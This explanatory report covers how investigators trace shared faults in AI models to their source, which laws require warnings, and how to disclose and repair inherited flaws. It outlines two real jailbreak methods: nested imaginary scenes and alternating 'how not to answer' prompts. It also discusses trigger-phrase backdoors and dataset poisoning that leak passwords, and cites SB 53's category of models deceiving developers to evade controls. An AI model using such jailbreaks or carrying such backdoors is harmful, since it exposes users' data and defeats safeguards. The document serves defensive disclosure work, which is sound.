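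Deleting suspicious answers is therefore not always a fair test of T. A better test is to have a model without the fault answer the same prompts, then train a second student, the control, on those answers with the same settings and random seed. *Beyond Owls* used this design for its letter-counting experiment, with 11,000 prompts. The control student scored 26.6%, the same as the untuned base, so the other student's improvement must have come from the teacher's answers and not from the prompts or the extra training.

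## Who must be notified under each diagnosis

Once the investigator has a likely cause, they can work out who is exposed to the fault and who can repair it. The law rarely guarantees these people a warning. Most of the relevant laws require companies that make or sell AI to report to public authorities, so an outside investigator usually has no legal duty to tell anyone.

### Recipients for each cause

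This table describes good practice, whatever the law requires:

| Diagnosis | Whom to tell | Who can repair the fault | Who can only mitigate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model fault | The model's developer, hosts, makers of derived models and deployers | The developer, then each maker of a derived model | Hosts, by adding a warning or replacing files; deployers, by filtering answers |
| Dataset fault | The dataset's curator and everyone who trained on it, including makers of unrelated models | The curator, for the data; each developer, for its own model | Hosts and deployers of all those models |
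| Tokenizer fault | The tokenizer's maintainer and everyone who adopted it | The maintainer, for future models; each adopter, by further training | Deployers, by respelling the trigger before the model reads it |
| Recipe fault | The recipe's authors and users | The authors, for the recipe; each user, by tuning again | Deployers, by filtering answers or switching models |
| Convergence | Each affected developer, separately | Each developer, for its own model | Deployers, though another model may have the same fault |

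Mitigation limits the harm from a fault without removing its cause, as a repair would. For example, a shop could block any reply that gives a number of days not found in its returns policy.

If the fault is in the base model, warning only the developer may achieve little, because derived models and quantized copies keep the fault until their makers rebuild them from the corrected weights. Warning only the deployers would leave each of them to build its own filter while the developer kept distributing the faulty weights.

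A dataset fault usually requires notifying the most people. Suppose developers trained three unrelated base models on the same faulty pages, and each model has 200 descendants. An investigator who blames the dataset would have to notify the makers of all 600 descendants, instead of the 200 they would warn if they blamed one base model. The dataset's curator can correct the data, as LAION did, but not the models already trained on it.

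A tokenizer's maintainer is in a similar position, since existing models depend on the old vocabulary. If the fault is in a fine-tuning recipe, the notice should also go to users whose models seem fine. Fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned some base models but not others, so a recipe that was harmless on one base model may cause harm when its user switches to another.

The investigator has the most work to do per recipient when the diagnosis is convergence. No supplier can fix the fault or pass on the warning. A developer has little reason to act on evidence from somebody else's model, so each notice needs results from the recipient's own model.

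### Duties in force in December 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission publishes the Act's current text online, including *Article 25*, *Article 53* and *Article 73*. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, is also taking effect in stages.

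These duties already apply:

| Law | Trigger | Party bound | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market | The model's provider | Companies that plan to build the model into their systems; the public, for a summary of the training data | Keep the information up to date; no fixed time for reporting a new fault |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
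| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | The product's manufacturer | The national computer security team, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and affected users | Authorities: early warning in 24 hours and full notification in 72, then a final report |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |

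#### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 53 comes closest to a duty to warn downstream companies about an ordinary fault. It requires a provider to give companies that integrate its model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and to keep that information current. If A's developer knows that A often invents deadlines, this arguably belongs in the documentation. But a provider can make an updated version available without alerting everyone who read the previous one, and the article sets no deadline for adding a newly discovered fault.

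The article also has large exceptions. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, don't have to give downstream companies this information unless the model has systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of their training data. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces another exception, which gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, as many widely used base models were.

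Article 55 covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, or 7% of the threshold. Most of the base models that small companies can afford to run are therefore outside Article 55.

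For models above the threshold, Article 55 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Invented return deadlines would be unlikely to meet this definition.

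The article gives no number of days. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They send the reports to the AI Office, not to the makers of derived models.

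A company that fine-tunes A does not normally take on these duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that modify a general-purpose model become its providers only in exceptional cases.

#### Security faults in products

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must submit its final report on an exploited vulnerability within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, and its final report on a severe incident within a month. The manufacturer files once, through a single platform, and the national security team that receives the report normally shares it with its counterparts in every member state where the product is sold.

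Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the problem and what they can do about it. This is the only one of the four duties in the table that requires warning users about a particular fault.

A manufacturer must report a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that an attacker can exploit, only after learning that someone has exploited it. A backdoor that criminals use to extract passwords would count. If a chatbot gives customers wrong deadlines without an attacker causing it, that is a fault but not a vulnerability in this sense.

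Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarizes the Commission's July 2026 guidance, under which a manufacturer must report a vulnerability in a shared component only if attackers can exploit it, and have exploited it, in that manufacturer's own product. If attackers exploit it in only one of ten products built on the same model, the other nine manufacturers do not have to report it, but may do so voluntarily.

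#### When a model counts as a component

The Act applies to products with digital elements, which Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* defines to include software components that a company puts on the market separately. A model sold with the software to run it therefore seems to be a product in its own right. It also becomes a component when another company builds it into an app or device.

Hosted models are harder to classify. The definition also covers remote data processing, but only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A phone maker's own cloud assistant easily meets these conditions. Another company's general chatbot service fits them less well, although CMS's *AI in every product* advises that choosing a commercial service over an open model makes little legal difference to the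 business that integrates it.

The shops may be outside the Act if their chatbots run only on ordinary websites. A shop that puts the same chatbot into a phone app is more likely to have duties. Someone who shares a fine-tuned model without a commercial purpose is not a manufacturer under the Act, and a dataset by itself does not appear to be software.

#### Frontier models in California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Critical safety incidents include:

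- unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with a biological weapon
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law doesn't require the developer to tell companies that built products on the model. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public too.

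### Duties that have not started

Several rules that would help with a shared fault are law but do not yet apply:

| Law | Applies from | Trigger | Party bound | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | Large frontier developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(6) | 11 December 2027 | Finding a vulnerability in a component | The product's manufacturer | The component's maker or maintainer | On finding it; no number of days |
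| AI Act, Article 25 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Another company becoming a high-risk system's provider, or supplying a part of one | The original provider; the supplier and the system's provider | The new provider; the other party to the agreement | None |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The system's provider | The authority in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

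High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The earlier AI Act date applies to these uses, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Digital Omnibus postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but Article 73 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, published by Latvia's central bank, therefore gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports too. Even then, the Act will exempt most high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

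Article 73 could help authorities notice a shared fault. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of the reports. If two hiring tools built on the same model fail, one in France and one in Poland, the reports will go to different national authorities, but both must notify the Commission. The Commission could then spot the connection, though the article does not require it to warn the makers of a third tool built on that model.

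These rules may also give a provider less time to report a shared fault than a fault in one product. The provider has only two days to report a widespread infringement, which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

Article 25 sets out companies' duties to each other. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into one. The original provider must then tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

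The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs. The Digital Omnibus extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models and made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. The article sets no deadline for reporting a fault, so a provider that wants prompt warnings should ask for one in the agreement.

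Free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the written agreement, but general-purpose models are not, even when their weights are public. It is hard to see how this will work when someone downloads the weights without contacting the developer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out more broadly that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines.

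Under Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act, information goes in the opposite direction, from the product maker to the component's maker. A manufacturer that has developed a fix must also share it with the component's maker, according to the text in Cyberday's *Article 13.6*. Most of the Act's duties other than reporting start in December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Until then, telling the developer of a faulty base model is good practice for a product maker, but Article 13(6) does not require it.

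### The same fault under two diagnoses

Suppose the investigator first concludes that base A's weights cause the invented deadlines. If A is an open-source model without systemic risk, its developer owes the shops no information under Article 53. If A is a closed model, its developer should probably mention the fault in its documentation. None of the other duties applies, because nobody has attacked the chatbots and the mistake is not a serious incident.

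Further tests show that A learned the 37-day limit from the consumer-advice page in a public dataset, and that the developer of an unrelated model, E, trained it on the same page. E's developer and the dataset's curator now need to know, but the law still doesn't require anyone to tell them.

More duties apply when a fault is more dangerous. Suppose a particular phrase makes a coding assistant built on A reveal its users' passwords, and criminals are using the phrase. The investigator first blames A's weights and later finds 250 poisoned documents in the dataset.

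| Party | Needs to know if the fault began in A | Needs to know if it began in the dataset | Guaranteed a warning by law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the attacked assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes, from its manufacturer |
| A's developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makers of other products built on A | Yes | Yes | No |
| People who run A's weights themselves | Yes | Yes | No |
| The dataset's curator | No | Yes | No |
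| Developers of unrelated models trained on the dataset | No | Yes | No |

The assistant's manufacturer must also warn the authorities within 24 hours. The authorities may publish an alert that reaches some of the others, but that isn't certain enough to rely on in the later rows of the table. If A's developer sells A as software and learns that criminals are exploiting it, the developer also becomes a reporting manufacturer and must inform its own affected users, so some makers of other products would get a warning.

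From December 2027, the assistant's manufacturer will have to notify A's developer. The Act defines components as software or hardware, so A's developer probably would not have to report the poisoned documents to the dataset's curator unless a court or regulator read the definition more broadly.

The change of diagnosis adds two groups who need a warning, but the law doesn't guarantee that either will get one. Articles 25 and 53 provide for information to pass down the supply chain, and Article 13(6) will provide for it to pass up. Warnings about a dataset fault also have to pass between developers who may have no dealings with each other.

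### Who may hear nothing

Users of open-weight models are the largest group without protection. The open-source exemption removes the developer's duty to inform them, and the developer often doesn't know who they are, because anyone can download most models on Hugging Face without giving a name. A derived model may also pass through several volunteers, none of whom has a duty to pass on a warning.

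Under the provisions in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, a commercial manufacturer that builds such a model into a product will have to take care that third-party components don't compromise the product's security, including open-source components supplied outside any commercial activity. This gives the manufacturer a reason to look for warnings but does not oblige anyone to issue them.

Users of public datasets, tokenizers and recipes have even less protection. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the main actors into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, which leaves out dataset curators and tokenizer maintainers. A company that sells a dataset for a high-risk system might count as a component supplier under Article 25, but a volunteer who publishes one under an open-source licence would be exempt.

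The public training-data summaries partly solve this problem. If a model's summary names the faulty dataset, the investigator can notify the model's developer. This also helps with open models that are otherwise exempt, because their developers must still publish summaries. But a summary covers billions of documents, so it is unlikely to mention a single consumer-advice page, and many older models will have no summary until August 2027.

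When several companies' models have the same fault by convergence, each company's duties depend only on what happens with its own model. One developer may have to report a serious incident to the AI Office while another, whose model has the same weakness, never hears about the incident.

All these groups get a warning only if the investigator or an upstream party chooses to send one, with a timetable and through a channel that suits the fault.

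### Giving notice before the cause is certain

Waiting for proof can leave people exposed for months, especially if the deciding test requires retraining a model. The reporting laws don't require companies to wait. Article 73 will require a report once the provider sees a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused the incident, and it allows an incomplete first report. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning is also due well before the final report.

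act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, but that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. This assurance covers reports to authorities, so a company that warns its customers privately may not have the same protection.

A provisional notice should separate the failure, which the investigator has observed, from the cause, which is still an inference. For the shops, it might read:

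> In our tests, chatbots built on base model A invented a return deadline in 58% to 62% of replies, compared with 4% to 6% for chatbots built on base model B. The cause is probably A or its tokenizer, but we cannot yet tell which. A may have learned the mistake from its training data, in which case unrelated models could be affected. Could you please run the attached questions on your model and send us the results? We will write again after comparing A with a separately trained model that uses the same tokenizer.

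Recipients can judge from the rates how serious the failure is, and they can use the questions to check their own systems without accepting the diagnosis. The last sentence gives the result that could change the conclusion. A subject line like "Invented deadlines in chatbots built on A" is safer than "Fault in A" because it will still be true if the cause turns out to be the tokenizer.

When two causes remain possible, the notice should go to the recipients for both. In this example, that means everyone in the table's base-model row and everyone who adopted A's tokenizer. The developer of a separately trained model with that tokenizer would welcome the warning and may be able to supply the missing comparison.

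#### What to ask of each recipient

How sure the investigator needs to be depends on the action requested in the notice. If p is the probability that the recipient's model has the fault, L is the loss that acting would prevent and c is the burden of acting, the request is worthwhile when p × L > c, or equivalently when p > c/L.

Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that E has the 37-day fault, and that leaving it in place would cost E's developer €20,000.

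| Request | Cost | Probability needed | Worth asking at 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 200 test questions | €200 | 1% | Yes |
| Filter deadlines for a month | €2,000 | 10% | Yes, if the filter would prevent the whole loss |
| Tune the model again | €15,000 | 75% | No |

The €200 test would also settle most of the uncertainty, so E's developer should run it before paying for anything else. Whoever sends a provisional notice should therefore usually request tests and temporary safeguards, and wait for stronger evidence before requesting expensive repairs.

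### The cost of a mistaken attribution

A false accusation can provoke a lawsuit, lead to needless retraining, or drive away a developer's customers. News reports of an accusation stay online, as those about Huawei's Pangu model have, so a later correction may not undo the damage.

A wrong diagnosis can harm other people more than those it blames. If the investigator blames A when the dataset is at fault, the warning won't cover the other two base models in the earlier example or their 400 descendants. Worse, a customer told that A is the problem may switch to one of those models and assume it is safe.

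Blaming the dataset when the fault is only in A usually does less harm than the reverse. The makers of 600 descendants test their models, and 400 of them find nothing. At €200 a test, that wastes €80,000, but everyone who needed the warning gets it. When the evidence doesn't favour either cause, it therefore makes sense to notify the wider group, provided the notice describes the dataset as a possible cause and doesn't accuse its curator.

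A hasty repair can also destroy evidence, especially if A's developer changes several parts at once. Article 73 will prohibit providers of high-risk systems from making changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until they have informed the authorities. Even without that rule, the developer should keep an unaltered copy of the model and test each repair on a separate copy.

If the diagnosis changes, the investigator should send a correction to everyone who received the first notice, including those who no longer need to act. The correction should state which new result changed the conclusion, whether earlier safeguards are still useful, and who else now needs a warning. A developer cleared by the new evidence may also want a statement to show its customers.

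## How to disclose an upstream flaw to the systems that inherit it

The law guarantees so few warnings about a shared fault that the investigator usually has to organize them. Security researchers do this through coordinated disclosure: they tell those who can fix a flaw before publishing it, on an agreed timetable. They developed the practice for ordinary software, where a supplier can often send everyone the same patch. The people who need a repair to a base model have usually changed its weights, so a single patch may not work for all of them.

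### The procedure

For a fault in base model A, the investigator would take these steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. Save the prompts, replies, settings and dates, and a hash of the weights if they are available. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so others can confirm that they have the same copy.
2. Contact A's developer privately.
3. Look for derived systems, using model pages and lineage tests. A's developer may know of customers that outsiders can't see.
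4. Agree a timetable for the first reply, the fix and publication. Agree too on what would bring publication forward, such as a leak.
5. Give recipients a safe test.
6. Help to release the fixes. The developer publishes corrected weights under a new version number, and makers of derived models rebuild theirs.
7. Publish the finding, with the affected versions and what deployers can do.
8. Retest the repaired base and its descendants.

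Searching for derived systems comes before setting the timetable, because dates that suit A's developer may be far too early for someone who has to tune a model again.

A safe test shows the fault without causing harm. For the invented deadlines, the original questions are enough. For a jailbreak, the investigator can put a made-up code word in the model's instructions, tell the model to keep it secret, and check whether the attack extracts it. For a backdoor that reveals passwords, the test can use fake ones. The backdoor test still reveals the trigger phrase, so before publication only recipients who can keep the test private should get it.

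The recipient may never have handled a report like this. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written for volunteers who maintain software written in PHP, describes a private report as a head start, not a breach. It advises them to validate and assess the report before deciding what to do, which is much easier if the report includes the information they need.

### What a useful report contains

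For the shops' fault, a report to A's developer could contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact release of A, with the hash of its weights, and which other releases remain untested |
| Test conditions | The questions, number of answers per question, temperature and chat template |
| Failure rate | 58% to 62% for chatbots built on A, 4% to 6% for those built on B |
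| Lineage evidence | Results of the tests that link each failing chatbot to A |
| Confidence | High that chatbots built on A fail more often; lower that A's weights are the cause |
| Alternative causes | A's tokenizer, or a web page in A's training data |
| Temporary protection | Block any deadline that is not in the shop's policy |

A disclosure should give a separate confidence estimate for each claim. Suppose the investigator is 95% sure that a model descends from A and 80% sure that the fault is in A's weights. If the fault is there, the chance that it survived the model's fine-tuning is 90%. The chance that the model inherited the fault is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68%. The model's developer can improve on that estimate by running the test, but A's developer needs to know the 80% estimate for A's weights.

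### The 2025 notice about two jailbreaks

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes researchers' reports to companies and publishes notices. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) describes attacks that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost identical wording.

In one attack, called Inception, the attacker asks the chatbot to imagine a scene and then a second scene inside the first where the chatbot's safeguards don't apply. In the other, the attacker asks the chatbot how it should not answer a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. CERT/CC listed eight affected products for Inception and seven for the other attack.

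It published the notice on 25 April 2025, but the companies had not all had the same warning:

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft's Copilot is on both lists of affected products, but the notice has no entry for Microsoft, so readers can't tell when the company learned of the flaw.

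CERT/CC lists DeepSeek's chatbot as affected by both attacks, but the company's official status for Inception is "Not Affected". In its statement, DeepSeek calls the attack a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, but doesn't deny that it worked. A deployer who checked only the status would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek's model was safe from Inception.

The notice also lacks much of what a deployer would need, including model versions, success rates and a test. It made sense to leave out the exact prompts, since anyone could have copied them. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to stop the attacks, but didn't say which ones. Without version numbers, a company with a product built on one of these models couldn't tell whether it was using a repaired one.

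CERT/CC inferred a "systemic weakness" from the similar wording, but the notice identifies no shared component. Jailbreaks often transfer between separately trained models, so these models may well have developed the same weakness independently. In that case there was no upstream owner to contact, and CERT/CC was right to approach each company.

### Where to send a report

The best starting point is usually the developer's security contact, which many companies publish in a file called security.txt at a standard address on their website. OpenAI's file, for example, gives a reporting page, an email address and an encryption key. But a security team may not handle faults in a model's behaviour, so the investigator should ask which team will deal with the report. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations and directs people to separate channels for them.

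#### Model hosts

A host such as Hugging Face can put a warning on a model's page, where people see it before downloading. This works less well for the model's descendants. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 models on the site that a security database had flagged for unsafe files, backdoors or similar threats. Public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them. The flagged models had 419 recorded descendants, but only 43 of those had been flagged themselves.

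The other 376 descendants aren't necessarily safe. Nguyen and colleagues found that nobody had scanned most descendants of one widely used model. There are probably more than 419 descendants, because the study relied on the parent named on each model's page, and that name is often missing. An investigator should ask the host to warn the owners of known descendants as well as the owner of the base model.

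#### CERT/CC and shared reports

CERT/CC can help when a developer doesn't reply or when the same flaw affects several companies. Its notices are less useful for finding affected products because they mainly identify vendors, according to the disclaimer in one written by Cullen. In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed shared flaw reports for AI, which would suit a fault that affects several companies' models.

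#### The CVE system

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each known security flaw a standard number, which companies use to search for flaws in their own software. The official definition of a vulnerability, quoted in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, is a weakness in computational logic that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, a model's invented return deadlines don't meet this definition, but a backdoor that reveals passwords arguably does.

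People disagree about whether a CVE number should belong to the model or to the product. The chip company NVIDIA argues that an individual model is usually the wrong scope for a CVE, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around it. The CVE programme's AI working group similarly told the CVE Board in a draft playbook that most issues arise in applications of models. According to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, the group also suggested that attacks that only get past a filter generally shouldn't get a number, but those that expose personal data can.

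NVIDIA's argument works well for a file that runs malicious code when loaded, because a safer loader protects against every such file. It works less well for a backdoor in the weights. If ten products built on A each get their own CVE number, the maker of an eleventh could search for A and find nothing.

The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record gaps in identifiers and in matching flaws to products, but no clear consensus on wider changes. The programme has also proposed a pilot for leading AI companies, covering flaws that their AI systems discover but not faults in the models' own behaviour.

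### Looking up affected systems in a bill of materials

A public warning about a flawed upstream component helps only deployers who know they use it. To find out, a deployer could search its system's AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the system's parts, as soon as a warning appears.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a recommended minimum for such lists. It includes each model's version and hash, the model it was fine-tuned or distilled from, its tokenizer type, its datasets and their sources, and a link to the producer's security contact. Recording distillation is especially useful because comparing weights can't detect it.

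After a warning about A, a shop could search its lists for A's hash, but this finds only exact copies, not fine-tuned or quantized versions, whose files are different. To find those, the shop has to look up each model's parent, then the parent's parent, and so on until it reaches A or the records stop. If the investigator later blames a dataset instead, the shop can search the dataset entries without investigating its systems again.

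The G7 list is voluntary, and the working group warns that a bill of materials isn't enough by itself. Deployers also need to connect it to security advisories and scanning tools. The list doesn't specifically mention chat templates, quantization or reward models, although any of these could be involved in a shared fault.

Existing model pages contain too little information to fill in such a list. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100 for lists that an automatic tool made for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads.

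| Information | Share of lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Tokenizer type | 61.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Any entry raises the score, even if it says nothing useful. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions contained anything meaningful. On the other hand, the zero for training may partly reflect limits in what the tool could extract. The fields that Erfan and colleagues counted don't include the parent model, the most important field for tracing an inherited fault. Because the researchers generated the lists themselves, the results don't show how many companies keep their own.

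A complete list can still contain errors. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that most research on automatically generated lists for ordinary software finds accuracy problems. One tool listed an average of 13.71% of the libraries in Python projects more than once.

A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a system is unaffected. If 40% of models name their parent, and a chatbot is three generations from A, the chance that all three links are on record is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, assuming the records are independent.

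### How early to warn everyone

Early notice lets companies protect themselves before a repair exists. A shop can block a trigger phrase or switch models the same day. But anyone who receives the warning might leak it, which would expose companies that can't act yet. Suppose that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others:

| Makers of derived models told | Chance of at least one leak |
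|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |

Warning the makers of 200 descendants privately is therefore not very different from publishing. But the investigator can't wait until every copy is safe, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and some of the people who adapted them may no longer maintain their versions.

The right choice depends on the flaw. Attackers gain little from knowing that a chatbot invents return deadlines, so that flaw only needs to stay secret until A's developer has had time to check the report. If criminals are already using a trigger phrase, keeping it from deployers mostly helps the criminals. The choice is difficult when a flaw is serious and attackers don't yet know about it.

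#### OpenAI's plan for widely used software

OpenAI proposed a procedure for such cases in October 2026, after a two-month effort to fix two critical flaws in PHP. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run on PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with finding one flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, found both independently.

Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the plan's five stages:

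1. The software's maintainers and outside researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix. They use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organizations get early notice, such as a hosting company that can test temporary protection.
3. The responders inform governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

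The maintainers decide who learns of the flaw early. They consider whether an organization can protect others, how long it needs and whether it can keep the information safe. They reconsider the timetable if someone exploits or leaks the flaw, if a public patch reveals it, or if delay increases the danger.

The PHP project issued fixes for four versions on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the process broke down when the flaws were disclosed. Many sites had gone offline in anticipation, and companies around the world rushed to install the patches.

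A fault in base model A would be harder to handle in several ways:

| | PHP | Base model A |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the repair | The PHP project | A's developer, then the maker of each derived model |
| What users do | Install a new version | Replace or rebuild their model |
| How they know they are affected | The version number | Lineage records, which are often missing |
| How they check the repair | The attack stops working | The failure rate falls, perhaps not to zero |

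The plan also needs a maintainer to take charge, and there is none when separately trained models converge on the same weakness.

Its rule for choosing early recipients is still useful. A host that serves A to hundreds of shops could filter a trigger phrase for all of them, so it should hear about the flaw before any individual shop does. Accounts that republish A in quantized form should also hear early, because many people download their copies. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to repair old software versions that no longer receive updates, a problem that downloaded models have from the start.

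### Repairing the descendants

When an organization finds a fault in a base model, Nikolić and colleagues suggest that it could revoke, retrain or fortify the models derived from it. Revoking a model is quickest but leaves its users without a service, and fortifying it, for example with a filter, is only mitigation. How to remove the fault depends on how the maker built the derived system:

| Derived system | Repair once corrected weights exist | Main difficulty |
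|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Quantize the corrected weights | People keep using the old file |
| LoRA adapter | Load it onto the corrected weights | Its maker trained it for the old weights |
| Fully fine-tuned model | Repeat the fine-tuning | The maker needs the original data and settings |
| Merged model | Repeat the merge | Every faulty parent needs a repair first |
| Model distilled from A | Replace A's faulty answers and train again | Correcting A doesn't change what the other model learned |

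If the tuning data is lost, the maker of a fine-tuned model can try adding the changes from the original fine-tuning to the corrected base weights. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the old base and 0.53 in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning added 0.03, so if the weight is 0.46 in the corrected base, its new value is 0.49. This method relies on the repair and the fine-tuning not interfering with each other, which only testing can confirm.

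Even easy repairs may not spread. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the 24 descendants of a popular model for judging whether text is positive or negative. The security database had flagged the model because loading its file could run malicious code. A safer file format was available, but only four descendants used it. Changing the format requires no training, so makers may be even slower to adopt repairs that require it. This evidence is about unsafe files, though, and we can infer little from it about how often a correction to a model's behaviour reaches its descendants.

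The final retest should use new questions, because A's developer may have trained the corrected version on those in the report. If a model gives 300 independent answers without inventing a deadline, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. The test should also include shops whose policies do have a deadline, since otherwise a model that refuses to state any deadline would pass. Each rebuilt descendant needs its own test, because fine-tuning can bring a fault back. The investigator should then update the published notice to show which descendants passed, which still fail and which remain untested.
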